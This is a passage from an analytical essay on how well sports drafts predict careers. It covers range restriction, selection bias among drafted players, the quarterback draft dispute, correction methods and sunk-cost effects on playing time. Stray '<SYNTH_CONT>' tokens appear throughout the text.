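Their comparison across the boundary between rounds is less informative. Picks 21 to 32 had an average grade of 63.8, and picks 33 to 44 averaged 64.4. A steady decline would put the earlier group only about one point ahead, which is smaller than the margin of error on the difference, about 2.6 points.

Shaffer and Shaffer assigned a grade of 35 to released players and 45 to those who hardly played, and these grades affect all the results. Real season grades ran from the high 40s to the low 90s. Suppose that six of the ten players at one pick average 65 and four receive 35, for an average of 53. If one of those four had averaged 65 instead, the overall average would be 56. That three-point change is about 30 times the expected difference between neighbouring picks.

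The assigned grades also affect the difference between rounds. Teams released early-round players far less often, so part of the 0.16 reflects who kept his job rather than who played well. Assigning 0 instead of 35 would have penalised the later rounds even more. Shaffer and Shaffer graded only the first five rounds, but the degrees of freedom they report for this test correspond to seven rounds. Recalculating the share for five rounds gives roughly the same result.

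Averaging without taking differences has the opposite effect. *Redefining the draft pick valuation in the National Football League* averaged football careers at each of 262 picks over 20 years, and a curve fitted to the averages reached an *R*², or share of variation explained, of 0.90. That figure applies to the averages, not to individual careers. If draft position had a correlation of 0.5 with individual careers, it would explain 25 percent of the variation among players. Averaging 20 players at each pick would divide the remaining 75 percent by 20, raising the share explained to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0375), or 87 percent. The same amount of skill can therefore produce a correlation near zero or a nearly perfect curve, depending on how the analyst processes the data.

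### Comparing the four sports

Koz, Fraser-Thomas and Baker compared all four leagues in *How good are professional sports drafts at predicting career performance?*, using regression to relate career performance to draft round for 10,800 players drafted from 1980 to 1989. In hockey and basketball, they found no relationship after the first round. In football, the relationship was weak for both offensive and defensive players. In baseball, it was moderate for pitchers' statistics but weak for the length of their careers, and it was weak on both measures for batters.

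Taken at face value, these results suggest that baseball teams forecast best, at least for pitchers, which is surprising because they draft some players straight out of high school. The method may partly explain this. Koz and colleagues' test assumed that performance falls by the same amount from each round to the next, but value usually falls steeply at first and then levels off. Grouping picks by round also treats the first and last picks of the first round as equal, which ignores differences between players where they are largest.

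*Getting to First Base*, a study of how baseball players develop, cites a comparison of four leagues in which baseball was the only sport where career games played did not differ significantly between draft rounds. But Spurr's study of the baseball draft, as summarised by Boulier and colleagues, found that earlier picks were more likely to reach the major leagues. Both findings can be true if the draft predicts which players will reach the majors better than it predicts how long they will stay there.

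The measured accuracy of a draft therefore depends on whether a study includes players who never appeared. *Does Relative Age Affect Career Length in North American Professional Sports?*, which also covers the drafts of the 1980s, includes only players who played at least one match. That suits a study of career length, but a test of draft accuracy using such a sample would omit most late-round failures and make the rounds look more alike.

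Bill James studied the baseball drafts from 1965 to 1983 and found that the value of picks fell steeply near the top. According to an author comment on *Do NFL teams overvalue high draft picks?*, James estimated that the first pick produced 6.6 percent of the total value of the first 50, and that pick *x* was worth (*x* + 5)/(*x* + 6) times as much as the pick before. By this formula, the 10th pick is worth 44 percent as much as the first, and the 50th is worth 12.5 percent as much.

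*Evaluating the Efficacy of Talent Identification and Development* (Farah, 2022) studied the 2007 to 2014 hockey drafts, measuring offensive and defensive performance separately. Teams' ability to predict performance dropped markedly after the second round for forwards and after the first for defencemen. This does not prove that the order of later rounds is random, because comparisons between adjacent late rounds have a milder version of the neighbour problem.

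Farah also cites a 2016 analysis by Schuckers that found a correlation of 0.4 between hockey's draft order and success, measured by games played and time on the ice. This is lower than the 0.56 to 0.60 for football careers, probably partly because hockey teams choose some players at 18, while football prospects are older and have usually shown their ability in college.

Part of the gap comes from how positions are handled. Boulier and colleagues ranked players only against others at the same position, while the hockey figure combines positions that accumulate games and minutes at different rates. Farah points out that a starting goalie typically rests for 20 to 30 games a season, and that a team's best defencemen play many more minutes than its forwards. These differences lower the correlation even if scouts judge every player correctly. No one has separated this effect from the effect of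 age.

For basketball, Farah cites a 2010 study by Coates and Oguntimein in which pick number did not predict NBA scoring or rebounds, even after they accounted for college performance. Teams use college statistics when they choose players, so a regression that includes those statistics measures only what pick number adds to them. The finding is also hard to generalise to whole careers, because first picks earn more than six times as many All-Star selections as 10th picks.

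*The NBA Draft* reports that first-round picks have become more accurate, but its measure does not test whether teams picked players in the right order. It uses the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of players' careers divided by their average. This fell from 0.837 for first-round picks in the 1980s to 0.421 for those of 2010 to 2015, while the second round stayed between 1.06 and 1.25. A lower figure means the players' careers were more alike. If all 30 first-round players had identical careers, the figure would be zero, even though the order in which teams picked them would have made no difference. Players drafted after 2010 also had less time for their careers to diverge.

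None of these basketball and baseball results is a rank correlation, so they can't be compared directly with the figures for football and hockey.

| Sport | Main result | Features of the sport | Features of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | Rho of 0.56 to 0.60 for career length and production | Older prospects with several years of college play | Compares players within a position; includes some very long drafts |
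| Hockey | Correlation of 0.4 with games and ice time | Prospects as young as 18 | Combines positions with different playing time |
| Basketball | Pick does not predict scoring or rebounds, but All-Star selections fall steeply | Small teams, in which a few stars dominate | Includes college statistics as well as the pick |
| Baseball | Medium relationship for pitchers, small for batters | Some prospects come straight from high school | Uses rounds instead of individual picks |

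The evidence that career value falls steeply over the first picks in every sport is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the sports by draft accuracy. A fair comparison would apply one statistic, such as concordance, to the same number of picks in each league. It would compare players within positions, include draftees who never played in the league, and follow everyone long enough to account for the years teenage hockey and baseball players spend in the minor leagues.

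## What goes wrong when only drafted players are counted?

Most studies of draft accuracy cover only drafted players, and some cover only those who went on to play regularly. Leaving out the other players can make a good ranking look almost worthless, because the ranking correctly put most of them low. It can also hide serious mistakes, such as teams' failure to draft the quarterback Warren Moon, who later threw 6,786 passes in the NFL.

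### Three filters

The strictest studies count only players who were drafted, appeared in a game, and played enough for their rate statistics to be reliable.

The draft removes the most people. Craig and Winchester (2020), in *Predicting the National Football League Potential of College Quarterbacks*, followed 590 quarterbacks who finished playing at the top level of college football between 2005 and 2013. NFL teams drafted about 19 percent of them, and 10 percent played in the league. Few undrafted players have great careers. Boulier and colleagues found that only four undrafted quarterbacks, including Moon, threw enough passes to rank among the top 50 of their period.

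The other two filters mostly remove late picks. These are Boulier and colleagues' figures for quarterbacks drafted from 1974 to 2005, with an allowance for careers still under way:

| Pick | Quarterbacks drafted | Played at least one season | Played at least five seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 61 | 100% | 80% |
| 31–60 | 33 | 97% | 70% |
| 61–90 | 43 | 88% | 50% |
| 91–120 | 46 | 83% | 46% |
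| 121–150 | 37 | 87% | 43% |
| 151–180 | 35 | 66% | 23% |
| 181–210 | 47 | 60% | 28% |
| After 210 | 171 | 32% | 14% |

Requiring five seasons of play removes a fifth of the top 30 picks but 86 percent of those taken after pick 210. The late picks who remain turned out far better than teams expected. A study with this filter therefore compares most of the early picks with a small, exceptional group of late ones.

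If the outcome is games played or total value, an excluded player who never played has a known result, usually zero, and leaving him out is the analyst's choice. His outcome is missing only if the analyst wants to know how well he would have played.

### Why a narrower field lowers the correlation

Range restriction is the fall in a correlation when we observe only a narrow band of candidates. Eric Loken, a measurement specialist, gave an example from golf in the comments on Gelman's *Berri Gladwell Loken football update* (2013). Golf scores are plainly a valid measure of golfing ability, but a player's score in one round of a professional tournament barely predicts his score in the next, because everyone in the tournament is so good that the differences between players are small compared with the luck of a single round.

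The size of the fall follows from a short calculation. Suppose that ranking scores and career quality both have a standard deviation of 1 across everyone eligible, and that their correlation is *r*. The best straight-line forecast of career quality then rises by *r* for each extra point of ranking score, and the errors around the line have a variance of 1 − *r*². Now keep only a narrower group, whose ranking scores have a standard deviation of *u*. The line and the errors stay the same, but differences in ranking now account for a variance of only *r*²*u*². The correlation in the narrower group is

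$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

In general, *u* is the standard deviation in the narrower group divided by the standard deviation in the full one.

If NFL teams simply took the top 250 of about 3,000 candidates from a ranking with normally distributed scores, *u* would be 0.4. A correlation of 0.5 among everyone eligible would then shrink among drafted players to

$$r' = \frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{\sqrt{1 - 0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.16}} = 0.225$$

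The ranking has not changed, but putting 250 good players in order is harder than separating them from 2,750 weaker ones. Massey and Thaler mention that ratings had no relation to performance among players whom scouts predicted to be superstars. Even good ratings would correlate only weakly with performance in such a narrow group.

The psychologist Robert Thorndike set out the reverse calculation in his 1949 book *Personnel Selection*. It estimates the correlation in the full group from the one in the restricted group:

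$$r = \frac{r'/u}{\sqrt{1 - r'^2 + r'^2/u^2}}$$

The answer depends heavily on *u*. If the observed correlation is 0.225, the corrected one is:

| Assumed *u* | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.225 |

Thorndike's correction assumes that a straight line relates ranking to career value over the whole range, that the errors around it are equally large everywhere, and that selection used the ranking itself. Drafts violate the first two assumptions, with opposite effects. Career value falls steeply among the top prospects and is almost flat among the undrafted, so extending the line from the drafted players makes the corrected figure too high. But careers vary much more among top prospects than among undrafted players, nearly all of whom finish with no career value, which makes the corrected figure too low. The formula applies to Pearson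 correlations and is only a rough guide for Spearman's rho.

The third assumption has caused trouble in research on hiring. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that reviews of employment tests had overcorrected for decades. Reviewers usually knew *u* for only some of their studies and applied the average to the rest. In many of those other studies, the people tested already had the job and had been hired on some other basis, so the range of test scores had hardly narrowed. Sackett and colleagues advised against any correction without a sound estimate of *u*. They put the average validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.31, compared with 0.51 in a much-cited 1998 review.

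The same warning applies to an outside analyst's big board, because teams don't draft from it. If the board correlates 0.5 with the teams' ranking, and teams draft the top 250 of the 3,000 prospects they rank, *u* for the board is 0.89 instead of 0.4. Using 0.4 would greatly exaggerate the board's accuracy.

A sound correction estimates how well a ranking sorts all eligible players, which matters to a scout deciding whom to watch. But a team choosing between two players who will both be drafted needs the uncorrected figure.

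### When teams know something the ranker doesn't

Teams interview prospects, examine them medically and watch private workouts. If a player is near the bottom of an outside board and a team drafts him anyway, the team probably saw something good that the board's author could not. Low-ranked players who get drafted are therefore better than low-ranked players in general.

Suppose there are nine prospects, one for each combination of 1, 2 or 3 points of public merit and 1, 2 or 3 points of hidden merit. The value of a player's career is the sum of the two. An outside analyst sees only public merit and uses it to sort the players into three tiers. Teams see both kinds and draft the six players with a total of at least 4.

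| Board tier | Hidden merit 3 | Hidden merit 2 | Hidden merit 1 | Average, all players | Average, drafted players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top (public merit 3) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Middle (public merit 2) | 5 | 4 | 3 (undrafted) | 4 | 4.5 |
| Bottom (public merit 1) | 4 | 3 (undrafted) | 2 (undrafted) | 3 | 4 |

Across all nine players, career value falls by a full point with each step down the board. Among drafted players it falls by only half a point, because the only bottom-tier player drafted has the maximum hidden merit. The correlation between board and career drops from 0.71 to 0.50, and concordance drops from 0.79 to 0.73. The teams' own ranking is perfect in both groups, so counting only drafted players widens its lead over the board.

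Thorndike's correction raises the correlation only from 0.50 to 0.53, because the drafted players' public merit is almost as spread out as everyone's (*u* = 0.91). Most of the drop in the correlation comes from hidden merit, which the formula does not take into account.

Craig and Winchester's data have a similar pattern. They measured college passing in expected points added per 100 plays. The average was 7.1 for all 590 quarterbacks and 14.0 for the 61 whose NFL performance they analysed, but the standard deviation fell only from 5.67 to 5.18, which also gives a *u* of 0.91. College passing was the best predictor of being drafted, but among the 61, college rushing was significantly related to NFL performance and college passing was not. They conclude that rushing ability separates the better from the worse among quarterbacks who pass well enough to reach the league, and that scouts undervalue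 it.

That may be right, but selection could explain part of the result. A quarterback drafted despite mediocre passing numbers probably had other strengths, which would help him keep up with the better passers. The finding therefore doesn't show that teams should give less weight to passing when they choose from all 590.

### The quarterback dispute

The best-known argument about draft accuracy depends on these filters. In *Catching a draft*, Berri and Simmons (2011) studied how quarterbacks' draft positions related to their later performance and found "only a weak correlation". Early picks played more, but quarterbacks taken with picks 11 to 50 and 51 to 90 did better per play than those taken in the top 10.

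The economist David Berri has defended the result for years. He told Gelman (2010) that the data ran from 1970 to 2007 and that the result was much the same whether careers were measured after two years, eight years or anything in between. He and Simmons had also tried several measures, including passer rating, yards per attempt and their own estimate of wins produced. In The Ringer's *Why Is It So Hard to Predict the Next Great Quarterback* (2022), Berri said that draft position predicts who will play but not who will perform better per play.

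The journalist Malcolm Gladwell took the claim further in *What the Dog Saw* (2009), writing that Berri and Simmons had found "no connection" between where a quarterback was drafted and how well he played as a professional. The psychologist Steven Pinker, reviewing the book for the *New York Times*, replied that it was "simply not true" that draft rank was uncorrelated with success.

Gladwell answered in a letter, reprinted in *Gladwell Responds to Pinker's Review of His New Book* (2009). He now described the relation between draft position and total performance as weak rather than absent, and rested his case on the per-play figures. He had asked Pinker for his evidence and thought little of the three sources Pinker sent:

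- The blogger Steve Sailer had used Pro Bowl selections. He later gave the correlation with draft order as 0.33 for quarterbacks drafted from 1980 to 1999. Gladwell called the measure crude and also attacked Sailer's views on race.
- Criteria Corp, a company that tests job applicants, had published a blog post by Loken and a colleague. They found that the correlation with touchdowns per game survived when they required at least 100 pass attempts. Berri objected that touchdowns per game still depend on how much a quarterback plays.
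- Columbia Journalism Review's *Heisman Educators* pointed to a forecast based on college completion percentage and games started. It rated two of the failures from the first round of 1999 poorly and the two relative successes well. That is too few players to prove much.

Gladwell contrasted this material with the scientific literature. Pinker replied that, on the subject of sport, academics must answer to "an army of statistics-savvy amateurs", and that the amateurs were right in this case.

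Pinker already had academic support. Boulier and colleagues had finished a study that July, in which they found that draft order predicts the careers of quarterbacks and receivers fairly well, with correlations of up to 0.60. Teams took 95 quarterbacks in the top 60 picks, and the researchers counted 38 later picks who threw more passes than quarterbacks taken in the top 60 of the same draft. They still concluded that executives are "very successful" at evaluating talent.

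The two studies disagree mainly because they differ in how they treat quarterbacks who didn't play. Berri and Simmons' 100-play minimum leaves these players out of much of the analysis. Boulier and colleagues keep all 473 drafted quarterbacks, including 167 who never threw a pass in the league. They gave those 167 a passer rating of zero, far below what a poor quarterback would get, so their correlation for passer rating depends on an assumption about players with no passing record in the league.

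### What the playing-time filter does to the argument

In *Are early NFL draft picks no better than late draft picks*, the sports statistician Phil Birnbaum (2012) uses lottery tickets to explain the problem. Half the tickets have a 20 percent chance of winning $10 and the other half have a 5 percent chance. A buyer who can tell them apart takes the better tickets first. The better tickets produce four times as many winners, but every winner is worth $10, so a study of winning tickets alone would find that the buyer had no skill.

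Talent varies more than lottery prizes, so the filter should usually shrink the gap without removing it. Suppose talent averages 1 among early picks and 0 among late picks, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and coaches play anyone above 1.5. Then 31 percent of early picks and 7 percent of late picks play. The early picks who play average 2.14 and the late ones 1.94, so a true gap of 1 appears as 0.2.

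In baseball, early picks hit better than later ones even when only those who play are counted. A reader called MGL posted figures under Birnbaum's article for batters drafted since 2000, counting only seasons with at least 100 plate appearances. Batters taken in the first ten picks had an average weighted on-base average, a measure of batting production, of .360, compared with .340 for everyone else. MGL argued that if football scouts have similar skill, counting only those who play should not hide it completely.

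Football may be similar, though the gap is harder to detect. One of Gelman's readers looked at quarterbacks drafted in the first four rounds from 1985 to 2000 who had more than 50 plays. On the college version of passer rating, the top 10 picks and picks 11 to 79 both averaged 117, while picks 80 to 140 averaged 110, even though the sample left out quarterbacks who rarely played.

The estimates are also imprecise. Birnbaum examined a regression that Berri and Simmons used to predict performance in seasons of at least 100 plays. Berri and Simmons reported no significant effect of draft position, but their best estimate was that players picked 100 places earlier had passer ratings 1.9 points higher. Within two standard errors of that estimate, the true difference could be from about 5 points lower to 9 points higher. Birnbaum thought 1.9 points was close to what most fans would expect, so the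 regression can't refute the conventional view.

He also showed that the regression would be biased even if every quarterback played at first, because bad players leave sooner. In his example, each quarterback's rating equals the number of seasons he lasts. The first round produces quarterbacks rated 5, 4, 4 and 3, and the second round produces quarterbacks rated 4, 2, 1 and 1, so the first round is better by 2 points on average. The two 1s are gone after one season, and the 2 is gone after two. A regression with one row for each season a quarterback plays puts the gap at 1.15. If the first round instead produces four 4s and the second a 7 and three 1s, the first round is better by 1.5 points on average, but the regression estimate favors the second round by 0.86.

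None of this explains why picks 11 to 90 should outperform the top 10. Part of the reason may be that the worst teams get the earliest picks, as Berri accepts. Coaches may also play early picks when they would bench a late pick of the same quality. In the example with talent averages of 1 and 0, if early picks needed a talent of only 0.5 to play, those who played would average 1.51, compared with 1.94 for the late picks who played. The early picks would therefore look worse per play, despite being better as a group.

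According to Gelman, both sides accept that early picks have bigger careers and disagree mainly about why. Berri attributes this to opportunity, while Loken thinks coaches usually have good reasons for deciding who plays. Another reader made Berri's case with an analogy. If a company gives phones and expense accounts to the 15 salespeople it likes best and nothing to the other 15, the first group's higher sales don't show that the company can spot talent. The objection is fair, so totals such as passes thrown probably overstate how well teams forecast.

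But Berri's position holds only if the quarterbacks who sat on the bench were about as good as those who played, and the little evidence on them suggests otherwise. According to a reader of Birnbaum's posts, the analyst Brian Burke examined thousands of plays by quarterbacks who fell short of Berri and Simmons' minimum and found that they performed at about the 6th percentile. When Burke then assumed that quarterbacks who never played were as good as those who had played a little, which probably overrates them, draft position was still clearly related to performance. Berri replied that quarterbacks improve as they play, so short trials make them look worse than they are.

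Craig and Winchester studied 61 quarterbacks who had passed this filter. Scouts' grades and height together explained 21 percent of the variation in the quarterbacks' NFL performance, measured by a per-play rating, and height contributed almost nothing. This suggests that scouts can predict per-play performance at least somewhat. However, the study used the rating from each player's best season out of his first five, and a highly graded quarterback who plays in all five has more chances to have one good year.

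Gladwell's original statement was wrong for careers as a whole. Berri and Simmons may well be right about their narrower result, that draft position is only weakly related to per-play performance among quarterbacks who play regularly. One would expect roughly this result if teams were fairly good at choosing quarterbacks and coaches at deciding which ones to play.

### Estimating the missing careers

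Statisticians and computer scientists call the general difficulty the selective labels problem, after a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues. In their main example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him, and the judge may have noticed things that aren't in the records. Because judges differ in leniency and receive similar cases, the researchers could start with the defendants released by the most lenient judges and ask which of them a statistical model would have detained.

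Drafts offer no close equivalent, since all the teams choose from the same pool. The nearest thing is a long draft, such as the 12-round football drafts held through 1992. An analyst could use a big board to cut each of these to seven rounds and see how the discarded players did. This would test the board's advice to reject players whom teams drafted, but it would still leave out the undrafted players whom the board recommended.

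Analysts have three general methods for filling the gap. One, inverse probability weighting, counts each drafted player more heavily if similar players were unlikely to be drafted. In the example of nine prospects, teams drafted all of the top tier, two-thirds of the middle tier and one-third of the bottom tier, so the weights are 1, 1.5 and 3. Weighting raises the correlation from 0.50 to 0.59, still short of the true 0.71. It restores each tier to its full size, but the one player drafted from the bottom tier had great hidden merit and is also counted in place of two undrafted players who lacked it. The method works only if the analyst has all the information that affected both selection and careers, and if every kind of player had some chance of being drafted. An outside analyst rarely has teams' medical reports, and a player ranked 1,000th has practically no chance of being drafted.

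The economist James Heckman's correction, published in 1979, allows for hidden information. The analyst first estimates each player's chance of being drafted, Φ(*z*), from the ranking and other variables. The second step is a regression on drafted players only, with an added term:

$$E[Y \mid x, \text{drafted}] = \alpha + \beta x + \gamma\,\frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)}$$

Here *x* is the ranking score, *Y* is the career outcome, φ is the height of the normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The added term is large for players who were drafted despite a low chance of it, because they probably had more hidden merit than other draftees. If γ is positive, hidden merit helped players both get drafted and succeed, and β estimates how the ranking relates to career outcomes with that distortion removed.

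The method assumes that the hidden influences follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful when many careers are worth zero. In practice, it also needs something that changes a player's chance of being drafted but has no other effect on his career. Draft length is a candidate, since a player good enough for the ninth round was drafted in 1992 but not in 1994. But football introduced free agency in 1993 and a salary cap in 1994, and either could have affected careers directly. Being drafted may itself help a career, which would also violate this condition.

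Worst-case bounds, associated with the economist Charles Manski, avoid such assumptions. The analyst gives the missing players the worst possible outcomes, then the best possible ones, and reports the range. In the example, careers run from 2 to 6, so the bottom tier's average could be anywhere from 2.67 to 5.33. The top tier averages 5, so the analyst can't tell from the data alone whether it is better than the bottom tier. If the analyst also assumes that no undrafted player is better than the worst drafted one, the bottom tier's maximum average falls to 4 and the middle tier's to 4.33, which makes the top tier the best. This assumption is reasonable on average, though Moon shows that it can fail for individuals.

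| Method | What it requires | Credibility for undrafted players |
|---|---|---|
| Counting actual career totals | Records for the whole draft class | High, if the question is what players achieved |
| Thorndike's correction | Selection on the ranking itself | Low for an outside board |
| Inverse probability weighting | No hidden information | Low, except near the end of the draft if teams' reports are available |
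| Heckman's correction | Normality, and a cause of selection unrelated to careers | Doubtful, since a suitable cause is hard to find |
| Worst-case bounds | Known limits on the outcome | High, but the range is often too wide to be useful |

For most purposes, the best remedy is to score the whole draft class, including undrafted players who signed with a team, on career totals. The other methods are worth trying when the aim is to measure ability rather than achievement, but an analyst who uses them should report how much the results change with the assumptions.

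### The same problem in grant review

Research funders face a similar problem. At the US National Institutes of Health, panels of scientists score grant proposals, and the agency mostly funds those with the best scores. Researchers can count citations to a funded project's papers, but a rejected project may never take place.

*Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) studied more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with peer review scores one standard deviation worse had, on average, 15 percent fewer citations and 7 percent fewer publications. *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percent and found that, within that group, scores poorly predicted which projects would be productive.

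The two results are compatible. If scores follow a normal distribution, keeping only the best 20 percent gives a *u* of 0.47, and a correlation of 0.3 among all proposals would shrink to about 0.15. A funder that can afford only one good proposal in ten has to choose among the best, so Fang and colleagues' narrower group is the relevant one for it. That group can't be used to test whether reviewers are right to reject the bottom half.

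NIH institutes can fund a proposal ahead of others with better scores, presumably when they see merits that the score doesn't reflect. Such projects make the scores look less accurate than they are, just as an outside board looks less accurate when a team drafts a low-ranked player for good reasons that the board's makers didn't know. Tracking rejected applicants would supply some of the missing data, since some of them find money elsewhere, as some undrafted players find a team.

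## Does being drafted early itself improve a career?

David Berri argued that quarterbacks drafted early have bigger careers mainly because teams give them more chances. If he is right, any study that scores a ranking against careers has a problem, because the ranking partly produces the outcome that seems to confirm it. If a league drafted players at random and then gave out playing time strictly by pick number, draft order would predict playing time perfectly even though it contained no information about talent.

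### How a pick can change a career

Early picks tend to have good careers partly because teams tend to pick good players early, but draft position can also affect a career directly. A team pays an early pick more and passes up other players to get him, so it may keep playing him to justify the choice. Economists call it the sunk-cost fallacy when spending that can't be recovered sways later decisions. A general manager whose job depends on his draft choices also has a reason to be patient with them. Playing time helps a player improve, so draft position may affect even his ability. Bad teams usually choose first, so early picks also tend to face weaker competition for a place on the team.

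Some of this favouritism may be sensible. Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2013) point out in *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?* that a team may play a raw talent to develop him, or to persuade other teams that he is worth trading for. Most of the research is about whether teams behave irrationally, but a team's motive matters less for scoring a ranking than how much extra opportunity an early pick receives.

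### Minutes per pick in basketball

*Sunk Costs in the NBA* (Staw and Hoang, 1995) was one of the first large tests of the sunk-cost effect outside the laboratory. It examined how draft number related to playing time in each season from the second to the fifth for players picked in the first two rounds of the 1980 to 1986 drafts, adjusting for performance, position, injuries and trades. For each place later they were drafted, players played 22.8 fewer minutes in their second season and 13.8 fewer in their fifth. The gap between the 1st and 29th picks was therefore 638 minutes in the second season and 386 in the fifth, in a league where few players exceed 3,000 minutes a season. Teams also kept early picks longer.

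Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, expected this effect to disappear under closer examination. They collected data on 229 players from the 1986 to 1991 drafts and first repeated the original analysis, which gave similar figures of 22 minutes per place in the second season and 11 in the fifth. Then they tested other explanations:

- Early picks might play more because their teams have poor substitutes, so Camerer and Weber measured the performance of each player's likely back-ups.
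- Draft order might reflect skills that statistics miss. They added a pre-draft ranking by Don Leventhal, an ESPN analyst, which had a correlation of 0.67 with draft order.
- First-round players might play more because their contracts are guaranteed, which makes them cheap to use. They allowed for a separate first-round effect.
- If commitment explains the extra minutes, a player's draft number should matter less once he joins a team that did not draft him. They tested whether trades weakened the effect.

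None of these additions explained the effect of draft order, but a two-stage calculation reduced it. Camerer and Weber first predicted each player's performance from his past performance, his draft number and other facts about him. They then tested whether draft number still predicted minutes among players with the same predicted performance. This separates the minutes a team could justify by what draft position reveals about ability from the minutes it could not. The effect fell to 14 minutes per place in the second season and 2 in the fifth, and it was statistically significant only in the second and third seasons.

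The two-stage estimate is more useful for scoring rankings because it excludes playing time that the player's expected performance would have earned anyway. But it doesn't prove that sunk costs cause the remaining effect. The team that rates a player most highly is the most likely to draft him, so teams may be too optimistic about their own picks and slow to change their minds.

### Comparing players on either side of a cut-off

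Adjusting for performance works only if the statistics capture everything a coach sees. Regression discontinuity avoids some of this problem by comparing players just above and below a cutoff, who are treated differently but should have nearly the same ability. The 30th and 31st picks in a basketball draft are probably about equally good, but the 30th is a first-round pick with a guaranteed contract, while the 31st has to negotiate a contract that often isn't guaranteed.

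The analyst fits one line to the first-round picks near the cut-off and another to the second-round picks, and measures the gap where they meet:

$$Y = \alpha + \tau D + \beta(x-c) + \delta D(x-c) + \varepsilon$$

Here *Y* is playing time, *x* is the pick number, *c* is the cut-off (30.5), *D* is 1 for first-round picks and 0 for others, and ε is the part of playing time that the lines don't explain. The slopes β and δ allow for the ordinary decline from pick to pick, and τ is the jump at the cut-off. If the first-round line reaches 900 minutes at pick 30.5 and the second-round line starts there at 750, the estimated effect of being a first-round pick is 150 minutes.

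Leeds and colleagues applied this method to 409 players drafted between 1995 and 2005, using two cut-offs: the end of the first round and the end of the lottery picks, the early picks given to teams that missed the playoffs. The last lottery pick costs only about 5 percent more than the next player, so a jump in playing time at that cut-off would point to prestige rather than money. They measured playing time as a share of the minutes a player could have played, leaving out games he missed through injury or suspension.

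Leeds and colleagues found no sign that either status increased playing time in any of a player's first five seasons. The few significant effects were negative. In their second season, lottery picks played 9 to 15 percentage points less than expected from the trend among later picks. Leeds and colleagues suggest that a few unusual players in a small sample could account for this.

The small sample also limits what the null results can rule out. One of the main estimates for first-round status in the second season is a gain of 1.8 percentage points, with a margin of error from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 13. A gain of 13 points would be more than 500 minutes over a full season.

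Another problem is that Leeds and colleagues left out 229 of the 638 players drafted in those years, mostly because they never signed, had missing data or never played 500 minutes in a season. The playing-time requirement could hide a real advantage of being drafted in the first round. Suppose a guaranteed contract gets a mediocre 29th pick his 500 minutes, while a team cuts an equally mediocre 32nd pick. Only the 29th pick stays in the sample, where he lowers the first-round average.

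The number of players in Leeds and colleagues' data dropped abruptly at the start of the second round. They treated the drop as a possible threat to their comparison and argued that it did little harm, because performance per minute didn't jump at the same point. But we would expect an abrupt drop if first-round status itself helped players stay in the league.

Branson, Rischard and colleagues (2018) used the same cut-off to demonstrate a new statistical method in *A Nonparametric Bayesian Methodology for Regression Discontinuity Designs*. Their data covered 1,238 players, nearly everyone drafted between 1995 and 2016. Under the three methods they tried, second-round picks at the cut-off played an estimated 28 to 32 fewer games than first-round picks, and all three estimates were statistically significant. Second-round picks also played an estimated 407 to 641 fewer minutes, but the margins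 of error included zero. Branson and colleagues concluded that first-round players get more opportunities without being better.

Branson and colleagues' own figures leave some doubt about whether first- and second-round picks are equally able. Second-round picks did worse on box plus-minus, a measure of overall performance, and the gap was significant under two of the three methods. They preferred the third method partly because its result agreed with earlier reports of equal ability, so that result can't count as independent support for those reports.

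### The football evidence

*The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in the National Football League* (Keefer, 2017) found that football players drafted just inside the first round were no more productive than those drafted just outside it, but they earned more and started more games. Each additional 10 percent of salary-cap value, the amount a player's contract counts against his team's spending limit, led to 2.7 more starts.

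That figure comes from a "fuzzy" regression discontinuity, in which crossing the cut-off raises pay but doesn't fully determine it. The analyst divides the jump in starts by the jump in pay. If pay rose by 30 percent at the boundary and starts by 8.1, the result would be 2.7 more starts for each 10 percent increase in pay. This assumes that first-round status affects starts only through pay. If coaches also respond to the label "first-round pick", the estimated effect of pay includes the effect of the label, though the extra starts still aren't due to the player's ability.

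The NFL changed its rookie pay rules in 2011. According to Keefer's *The 2011 NFL Collective Bargaining Agreement and Drafted Player Compensation*, the new wage scale raised pay in the first two rounds, while a limit on annual growth reduced what players earned in later years. Keefer (2021) examined whether the change altered how sunk costs affect playing time and found an effect of similar size under the new rules. Second-round picks started a smaller share of games and took part in fewer plays than comparable first-round picks, but the difference was not evident after their first season.

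### Why the results disagree

| Study | Drafts | Comparison | Advantage for earlier picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staw and Hoang | NBA, 1980–1986 | Each place in the first two rounds | 23 minutes a season per place in year 2, 14 in year 5 |
| Camerer and Weber | NBA, 1986–1991 | Each place, at equal expected performance | 14 minutes in year 2, 2 in year 5 |
| Leeds and colleagues | NBA, 1995–2005 | Lottery and first-round cut-offs, regular players only | None found |
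| Branson and colleagues | NBA, 1995–2016 | First-round cut-off, nearly all draftees | 28 to 32 games |
| Keefer | NFL, old pay rules | First-round cut-off | 2.7 starts per 10 percent of pay |
| Keefer | NFL, new pay rules | First-round cut-off | More playing time in the first season only |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Staw and Hoang measured how much playing time fell with each later pick at equal performance, while regression discontinuity measures a jump at a cut-off. If favouritism declined by 23 minutes at every pick, the first pick would have a large advantage over the 30th, but Leeds and colleagues would correctly find no jump between the rounds. They do report that draft position had a significant effect of its own in about half of their analyses. In one set of third-season results, each later place near the lottery cut-off reduced a player's share of available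 playing time by 1.2 percentage points at equal performance. That is about 49 minutes over a full season, more than Staw and Hoang found, though the estimate is imprecise.

The pay rules also changed between the basketball studies. Before 1995, first-round picks negotiated their contracts, and the best got many years of guaranteed money. The 1995 labor agreement cut rookie salaries by 30 to 50 percent, so teams in the later period had less spending on rookies to justify.

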